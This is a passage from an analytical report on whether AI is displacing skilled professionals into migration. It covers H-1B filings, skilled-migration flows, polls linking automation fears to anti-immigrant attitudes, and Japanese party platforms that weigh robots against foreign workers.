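Comparing occupations under the same visa rules is one way to look for the effect of AI. Suppose H-1B filings fall by 50% for programmers and 30% for civil engineers (these numbers are invented). Both groups face the same fee, so the fee alone should not explain the extra 20-point drop for programmers. The comparison should leave out outsourcing firms, because they mostly employ programmers and the fee affects them most.

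The business cycle could still explain the difference. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* notes that occupations exposed to AI also tend to be sensitive to the wider economy, a common objection to studies that attribute job losses among young Americans to AI. If programmers' filings fell by 15 points more than civil engineers' in an earlier technology slump, AI could explain only about 5 of the 20 points.

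Demand for foreign workers can also change for reasons unrelated to technology. *Mobile Foreigners* (2026) examines American homeowners who took out low-rate mortgages before interest rates rose in 2022 and would pay far more if they moved. Employers in the places these owners were least able to move to sought more H-1B workers instead. Requests for new H-1B workers were about 20% higher in places where this effect was stronger by a typical amount. The increase lasted through 2024, so it could have hidden an early effect of AI.

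Destination countries have access to similar AI but set different visa rules, so comparing them can help separate the effects of the two. In 2025, H-1B registrations in the United States fell, as did German Blue Card visas for applicants abroad, even though Germany had just made the card easier to get. In Japan, the number of foreigners on the main visa for engineers and other specialists rose by 13.8%. That increase would be surprising if AI had sharply reduced demand for foreign professionals everywhere. A moderate effect in Germany and the United States is harder to rule out, because Japanese employers may have adopted AI more slowly or had a greater shortage of engineers.

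### Who is moving

Broader data on skilled migration show no rush of displaced professionals to rich countries. India remains the world's largest net exporter of highly skilled workers, with about 357,000 leaving and 132,000 arriving, according to the consultancy BCG (2026). The flow to the United States kept growing despite stricter policy there, and the United Arab Emirates attracted almost 194,000 people.

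Overall, though, fewer skilled people are moving abroad. BCG reports that moves fell by 13% among workers in science and engineering, 12% among AI specialists and 19% among researchers. If lost jobs were pushing large numbers of professionals abroad, moves should have risen. The drop could reflect a shortage of jobs abroad, stricter visa rules or a weak economy. BCG's figures combine people who moved after losing a job with people who moved for a better one, and the second group is probably much larger.

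Among American workers who changed jobs, the share who took a job abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025, according to the workforce data company Revelio Labs, which regards this as a structural change. But the rise began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and continued smoothly afterward, so AI is not an obvious cause. The share can also rise even if no more people leave. If 100 people change jobs and 3 go abroad, the share is 3%. If a weak job market then cuts domestic moves from 97 to 47, the same 3 people make up 6%.

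AI may attract some migrants instead of displacing them. *AI-Motivated Skilled Migration from Overseas in the European Union* (Grabowska, Reinold and Rahimli, 2026) introduces the term "AI-motivated migrants" and examines whether such people in the EU are satisfied and have their skills recognized. Research on people who have already arrived cannot measure how many others wanted to come but couldn't. That would require surveys in countries such as India or the Philippines. The surveys should ask about steps people have taken, such as paying for a language exam or applying for a job, because many people who say they would like to live abroad never try to.

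### From programmer to carer

Rich countries need carers and builders more than they need programmers, so a displaced professional might do better to change occupation as well as country. Lower pay deters most office workers from taking care jobs in their own country, but a migrant could earn more in a care job abroad than in an office job at home. Pritchett's estimate of $23,800 a year for an Indian worker in the United States who had not finished high school is twice the salary of the programmer in the invented example above.

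However, displaced professionals would face considerable barriers to entering licensed occupations abroad. A 28-year-old bookkeeper from Manila who spent a year learning German and three years training as a nurse in Germany would be 32 before earning a qualified nurse's pay. Licensing kept most Eastern European migrants out of some Norwegian occupations, and it would also keep a programmer from working as a qualified electrician until after several years of retraining.

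Care work that requires fewer qualifications is quicker to enter, for example through Japan's visa for carers. Giesing and Rude note that immigrants to Germany often work below their qualifications, which means many professionals already accept this kind of move. Better translation software may reduce the language barrier for builders and warehouse workers. It will probably help less in care, because carers have to understand immediately what a frightened resident is saying, and because visas such as Japan's would still require a language test.

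Migrants may also find it hard to change occupation after they arrive. Giesing found that when robots or AI affected their jobs, migrants in Germany were less likely than natives to switch sectors and more likely to move to another part of the country. They may have switched sectors less because of discrimination or because they knew less about the alternatives. A government that wants displaced foreign professionals to fill its care vacancies would therefore do better to offer training before they come than to expect them to move into care later.

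Governments might also close these routes. *The effect of recent technological change on US immigration policy* (Brey, 2024) found that members of Congress were more likely to vote to restrict immigration if technology had shifted workers in their districts toward manual jobs. AI could now cause the same shift on a larger scale.

### Which figures would change first

The table shows what each prediction implies for three kinds of figures, assuming that many professionals abroad have already lost their jobs to AI and that visa rules stay the same.

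| What happens to displaced professionals | People preparing to move | Employers' visa filings for office jobs | Actual moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| They leave to find similar work | Rise | Steady | Rise |
| Similar jobs abroad disappear too | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| They cannot afford to leave | Fall, though more want to go | Steady | Fall |
| They retrain for care or trades | Rise, especially in language courses | Steady or fall | Rise after several years |

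If AI displaces workers at outsourcing firms in India and the Philippines, graduate recruitment will probably fall first, because employers can stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, as German manufacturers did when they installed robots. But recruitment figures would not show whether the people who missed out on jobs then emigrated.

The best early measure of demand in the jobs that draw professionals abroad is the Labor Condition Application, a form that American employers must file before they apply for an H-1B visa. *Mobile Foreigners* used these forms to measure demand for foreign workers. Each form states the occupation, and there is no annual cap on the number filed, so the forms could show a fall in demand for foreign programmers even while employers were still using all 85,000 visas.

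Foreign applications for computing degrees could fall even earlier, because students choose a subject years before they look for work. Comparing them with foreign applications to other science courses at the same universities would help account for visa rules, which also affect applications. A drop in computing alone would suggest that students expect fewer jobs in it, whether because of AI or for some other reason.

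Records of actual moves come later but are harder to misinterpret. *Cross-Border Mobility of High-Skilled Digital Talent in the Age of AI*, a World Bank study by Liu and Khurana, uses LinkedIn data to trace moves by people with digital skills. LinkedIn profiles list previous jobs, so researchers could compare people from occupations exposed to AI with everyone else. But LinkedIn covers office workers much better than carers or builders, so the data would probably miss many professionals who had changed occupation.

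If displaced professionals began moving into care work abroad, the first sign would be more people in India and the Philippines booking German or Japanese language exams. Nurses and students also take these exams, so the total alone would be weak evidence. Exam centers could ask candidates for their last occupation, which would show a rising share of programmers and bookkeepers years before those people qualified as nurses abroad.

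## Surveys and politics: AI in the argument over immigration

A programmer in India who loses a job to AI can move to a richer country only if its voters and politicians allow it. Automation also affects those voters, and people who worry about machines taking jobs tend to be more hostile to immigrants. Some politicians and business leaders now argue that AI and robots make large-scale immigration unnecessary.

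### Fear of machines and hostility to migrants

Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020), in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, reported 12 studies with 31,581 participants in total. Seven used existing American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017. People who thought automation was worse for workers also had more negative attitudes toward immigrants. The link remained after allowing for political ideology and for worries about other threats to jobs, such as inflation and offshoring, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*

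Surveys like these cannot show that fear of machines causes the hostility, since a pessimistic person may dislike both machines and immigrants. The last study was therefore an experiment. Participants decided what percentage of each group of workers an imaginary company should lay off to cut costs. Some read that the company was restructuring, and others that it was adopting technology to automate many tasks. The automation group chose to lay off a larger percentage of immigrants. The decision was hypothetical, but the result suggests that automation itself can change how people treat immigrants.

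The 2016 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters, shows a similar pattern for people's actual jobs. Each occupation has an estimated risk, from 0 to 1, that computers could take it over. The odds of favoring tighter immigration policy were about 46% higher for a worker at the top of that scale than for one at the bottom with similar education, income, party and attitudes toward other ethnic groups. If half the workers in the safest jobs wanted less immigration, about 59% of similar workers in the riskiest jobs would. Asked to name the country's most important problem, respondents mentioned automation or technology in only three of 3,650 answers.

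These risk estimates predate modern AI. For example, they rated fashion design as fairly safe, whereas Schaal's newer ranking puts graphic designers among the most exposed. It is unknown whether designers and accountants will react as factory workers did.

Buzzelli (2023), in *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks*, studied six advanced economies and concluded that people who lose from automation wrongly blame migrants. That conclusion is only partly convincing. The Norwegian study found that migration made the losses from robots worse, so workers whose jobs are at risk from machines may have good reason to worry about competing with migrants for their next job. In the American survey, the link also appears among people in jobs that imports barely affect, such as restaurant servers, which suggests they are wrong to blame trade. However, servers do compete with migrants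 for work.

In three experiments, the political scientist Baobao Zhang showed participants evidence that automation was a bigger threat to jobs than immigration or trade. Participants did not change their views on immigration and trade, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). They also did not become more willing to support policies that prepare workers for new technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research center.

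Zhang's results also count somewhat against the idea that reminding people of automation makes them more hostile to immigrants. *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) suggests that robots might reduce prejudice by making the differences between groups seem smaller. The correlation between attitudes to automation and attitudes to immigrants is much better established than any effect of one on the other.

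### Robots and votes for the radical right

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voting in Western Europe between the late 1990s and 2016. A person's current job is a poor measure of exposure to robots, because a robot may already have pushed that person out of a factory. The study therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have had, given their skills and background and the jobs that existed in their region before robots spread. It combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots.

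People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work. That gap is large relative to average support for these parties in the sample, which was about 5%. In the north of France in 2002, where exposure varied most, the gap between the most and least exposed people reached 6.5 points.

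The result held after controlling for opposition to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status, so at least part of the effect seems to come from something other than hostility to immigrants. People more exposed to robots were less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy. A party that campaigns against immigration can therefore gain votes from automation even if automation doesn't change anyone's opinion of immigrants.

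AI could have similar effects. Colantone says people who lose from globalization and people who lose from automation tend to vote similarly. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, used an experiment with 6,000 respondents to ask whether AI might provoke a backlash like the one against globalization. But industrial robots mainly displaced people without degrees, while AI software mostly affects office workers, who tend to be better educated. In the American survey, more educated people were less likely to want immigration restricted.

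### What recent polls show

In June 2026, 71% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, according to the Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago*. Americans expect robots to start taking other people's jobs, but not their own, within five years, according to Semafor's *Americans worry robots will take jobs but not theirs, survey shows*.

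Unlike these polls, a Gallup and Northeastern University poll from about 2018 asked people to compare AI with immigration. It found that 58% of Americans thought AI was a greater threat to US jobs over the following ten years than immigration and offshoring, according to Axios' *Americans say AI poses greater job threat than immigration*. TechSpot reported that Republicans were the only group in which a majority, 52%, chose immigration and offshoring.

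In Japan, support for admitting more foreign workers fell from 71.8% in 2024 to 62.3% in 2025 and below 60% in 2026 (Adnkronos, *Support for More Foreign Workers in Japan Falls below 60 Pct*, 2026). Another poll was much more negative, with 59% of respondents in late 2025 opposed to actively accepting foreign workers, up from 46% a year earlier (Asia News Network, *Survey finds 59% of Japanese opposed to actively accepting foreign workers*, 2025). The polls used different questions, and the second came after an upper-house election. A survey around the February 2026 general election found that opinion depends heavily on the conditions attached to immigration (Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, *Japanese Public Sets High Bar for Immigrants*). The level of support is therefore hard to determine, but the first two polls both show it falling.

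In *Japanese attitudes toward immigration & foreign labors*, Okubo (2026) surveyed 8,100 Japanese workers in February and March 2026 about foreign workers and digital technology, and compared average answers by occupation. In occupations where more people worked alongside foreigners, such as care, construction and research, respondents were more likely to call foreign workers essential and to favor immigration. Workers in farming, transport and food service were more negative than their contact with foreigners would suggest. Professionals were optimistic about digital technology as a solution, while manual workers were skeptical.

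The skeptics' doubts deserve some weight because these workers hold the jobs that are hardest to fill. Okubo asked about digital technology, though, and they might be more hopeful about robots. Morikawa (2026) found that more than 80% of workers had positive views of expanding AI and robots at work, with stronger support where labor shortages were severe. The two results are compatible, because a carer can want a lifting machine without believing it will replace a colleague.

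### The case for choosing machines

In March 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, called cheap labor a "crutch" that holds back innovation. At a World Economic Forum meeting in 2024, Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, said that rich countries with shrinking populations and restrictive immigration policies could be winners, because they would develop robots and AI quickly. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, told the forum in January 2026 that AI made it hard to see why countries would need large-scale immigration, except by people with very specialized skills.

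Christopher Rufo, a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, summed up the idea in September 2026 as "Accelerate robots, decelerate migration." According to Bolt (2026), in *Here's How AI Could Help End Mass Migration*, Rufo also argued that President Trump has not cut unauthorized immigrants off from bank accounts because farms, hotels, builders and care providers depend on these workers and have powerful lobbies. If robots could do work that now pays $15 to $20 an hour, he argued, those employers would have less reason to resist.

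In Australia, the economist Leith van Onselen made a similar case in *Automation eliminates the need for mass immigration* (MacroBusiness, 2026). He opposes the view, which he attributes to business groups and the government, that Australia must bring in many workers because its baby boomers are retiring.

Vance and Karp reach similar conclusions for nearly opposite reasons. Vance expects scarce labor to lead to more machines, whereas Karp expects machines to make workers less scarce. These effects can conflict, because if AI pushes clerks into construction and care work, employers there will have less reason to invest in machines. Rufo calls robots and restriction a "mutually reinforcing system", but that holds only as long as restriction removes at least as many workers from a job as robots free up for it.

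The best evidence for Vance's claim comes from the tomato harvester, which California's growers adopted when they lost the braceros, and from the German regions where an inflow of workers reduced automation patents.

Machines also need no housing, schools or language classes. The Japan Innovation Party, part of the governing coalition, said in its June 2026 proposals, *外国人政策の総点検と今後の方針に関する提言*, that towns with many foreign residents have reached their limits in providing Japanese lessons, advice and services in other languages. CBO's budget estimates for recent US immigration suggest that such costs are a stronger argument locally than nationally. A national government could pass on some of its gain from immigration to the towns that bear the costs.

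### Replies to the case

Machines perform poorly in most of the industries Rufo lists. A robot working at a third of a person's speed would have to cost less than about $5 to $7 an hour to compete with a worker paid $15 to $20. If robots become cheap enough, employers will hire fewer migrants without any new law. Until then, the lobbies Rufo describes have good reason to resist one, as the lasting fall in farmland values after the bracero program ended suggests.

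The Migration Policy Institute notes that berry-picking robots and precise weed control have overcome barriers that people once thought would protect farm work from automation. It also says that economists have a poor record of predicting automation in the industries that employ many immigrants. That record is a reason not to assume that care and construction will always need as many people as they do now, and equally a reason not to cut immigration based on a forecast.

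AI robots seem to be spreading first in industries that already use industrial robots. A third of Japanese companies use or are considering them, led by makers of cars and other transport equipment, according to Ada Derana's *One in three Japan firms using or considering AI robots* (2026). The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs warns that AI in manufacturing will displace both local and foreign workers. Factory workers might then need new jobs while care homes remained short of staff.

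Labor scarcity can also discourage investment. *人手不足時代の外国人労働者の受け入れと共生の課題* (Daiwa Institute of Research, 2026) suggests that Japanese firms may be investing too little because they lack the staff to take on profitable work. It estimates that more foreign workers would add 0.4 percentage points a year to Japan's potential growth until fiscal year 2035, partly by raising productivity. The closures among South Korean factories that lost their guest workers in the pandemic support this concern.

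For comparison, Morikawa expects AI use at work to raise labor productivity by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year over the next several years. The two estimates measure different things, because the one for foreign workers includes the output of the added workers. But going by these estimates, Japan would probably lose about as much growth by giving up foreign workers as by giving up AI.

Some migrants design, install and maintain the machines. There is less disagreement about admitting them than one might expect. Karp makes an exception for specialized skills, and the Japan Innovation Party wants Japan to compete harder for highly skilled foreigners. American policy has been less consistent. The $100,000 fee on new H-1B workers from abroad makes foreign engineers more expensive to hire. According to the Migration Policy Institute, steep fees for sponsoring skilled workers can lead companies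 to move the jobs abroad.

Another reply is that a country can admit workers temporarily and stop if machines improve. This is sensible, since a country that admits workers for three years can then reconsider. But temporary status gives employers little reason to train people, as in South Korea, and some temporary schemes lead to longer stays. The Japan Innovation Party points out that Japan's ceilings count workers but not their families, who can join them once the workers qualify for the second type of Specified Skilled Worker visa.

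### How parties, employers and unions line up

Japanese parties disagree on limiting the number of foreigners and on what should replace them. The table is based on Adnkronos' *JIP, Sanseito Call for Cap on Foreigners in Japan* (2026), a report on party platforms for the February 2026 election, and on the parties' own documents, including *外国人問題に対する政策提言*, the December 2025 proposals of Sanseito, a nationalist party. The entry for Team Mirai, a new party that promotes technology, also uses an article in Asia Times.

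| Party | Limits on foreigners | Other answers to the labor shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democratic Party (leads the government) | No cap in its platform | Higher productivity, more people in work, higher birth rate |
| Japan Innovation Party (in the governing coalition) | Cap on the foreign share of the population and a limit on how fast it grows | AI, robots and other labor-saving technology |
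| Sanseito | Target for the foreign share and limits on foreign workers | Better pay and conditions in hands-on jobs |
| Conservative Party | Halt to immigration | Not given |
| Team Mirai | Higher entry and property taxes for nonresidents | Self-driving vehicles and AI agents |

Sanseito (参政党) opposes immigration without offering automation as a substitute. The party blames open-ended admissions for holding down wages, and its proposals mention AI only as a way to detect illegal employment. In its 2026 election bulletin, it promised not to address labor shortages through "easy" dependence on immigration. Its plan to improve pay fits the economic definition of a shortage, but higher pay mostly moves workers between sectors when the whole workforce is shrinking.

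Team Mirai's leader, Takahiro Anno, estimates that self-driving vehicles across Japan could do the work of about 3 million people. That is roughly the shortage the government expects in the 19 sectors that can use its two main schemes for foreign workers, but road transport accounts for only about 290,000 of it. Most of the gain would therefore depend on former drivers, or people who save time on the road, taking jobs in other sectors.

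Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has taken a middle position. In her policy speech of 20 February 2026, she said the government should work out how large a workforce Japan needs after allowing for productivity gains (内閣官房, *第221回国会における高市内閣総理大臣施政方針演説*, 2026). Her proposal extends the method behind the sector ceilings to the whole economy. Her party set no cap, apparently because businesses want more foreign workers.

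Germany's governing parties have not adapted immigration rules to what AI can do, and employers there object to the parties' plan to halve the quota for workers from the Western Balkans. Korean employers want guest workers to stay longer. Employers in both countries are also buying machines. Businesses usually want both foreign workers and automation, so the idea that a country must choose between them comes mostly from politicians and commentators.

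Unions have more divided interests, because scarce labor strengthens their bargaining position but machines can eliminate their members' jobs. German unions have traditionally accepted new technology because they believed firms that fell behind would close. It probably helped that German manufacturers cut jobs mainly by hiring fewer young people, who were not yet union members. In South Korea, unions opposed the proposals for cheaper foreign carers. Here unions agree with Vance that cheap labor is a problem, but they want higher pay for the people doing the work rather than machines to replace them.

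### Proposals to link immigration to automation

*Review admissions as productivity rises.* Japan already subtracts expected productivity gains from its ceilings, and the Japan Innovation Party wants the government to check its targets regularly and revise them as conditions change. To do this well, officials would need to know whether machines caused the gains. A care home that cannot hire anyone will also have more residents per carer, so reviewers would have to track residents' falls, pressure sores and staff resignations as well as that ratio. Otherwise, the government could mistake a worsening shortage for higher productivity and lower the ceiling.

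Immigration quotas should be tied to measured labor shortages. The German Federal Employment Agency's indicators would be a good starting point because they take account of pay. A quota based on vacancies alone would reward employers who kept pay low.

This kind of quota can also undermine itself. If a sector is short of 1,000 workers and the government admits 1,000 on three-year visas, the measured shortage falls to zero and so does the next quota. When the visas end, the shortage returns. The government can avoid this by estimating how many workers would be missing without the scheme, much as Japan does when it excludes Specified Skilled Workers from its count of the available care workforce.

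The case for capping the foreign share of the population depends mainly on how many newcomers a society can integrate, not on what machines can do. The Japan Innovation Party cites European experience as evidence that social tensions grow when the share passes 10%. Its proposals do not separate the effect of the share itself from the effects of rapid growth, poor housing or concentration in a few towns. Researchers could do that by comparing towns that reached similar shares at different speeds.

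A 10% cap would also do little to encourage automation soon. If the foreign population keeps growing by about 330,000 a year and the total population shrinks as projected, the foreign share of Japan's population will rise from 3.35% to 10% in about 20 years. A limit on yearly growth, which the party also wants, would affect employers much sooner.

Vance's argument points toward cutting admissions first and letting firms respond. This policy is most likely to work where a suitable machine is already on sale, as with tomatoes in 1964, and least likely where none exists, as with lettuce. A government could test it in one sector first. Restaurants in Japan, which have nearly filled their visa places, are a good candidate. Employers would also have to believe that the limit will last. A schedule of small annual cuts, agreed by the main parties, would be more credible than one large cut.

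The Migration Policy Institute recommends immigration rules that work under different technological scenarios, giving more weight to adaptability and less to current labor shortages. This makes sense for people who may stay for 40 years, but it is hard to put into practice because an immigration office can check a diploma more easily than it can judge whether someone will cope with losing a job. The institute suggests borrowing skills tests and simulations from private employers. Governments could check whether these tests work by giving them to new arrivals without using the results, then seeing whether those with higher scores recover their earnings better after AI changes their occupations.
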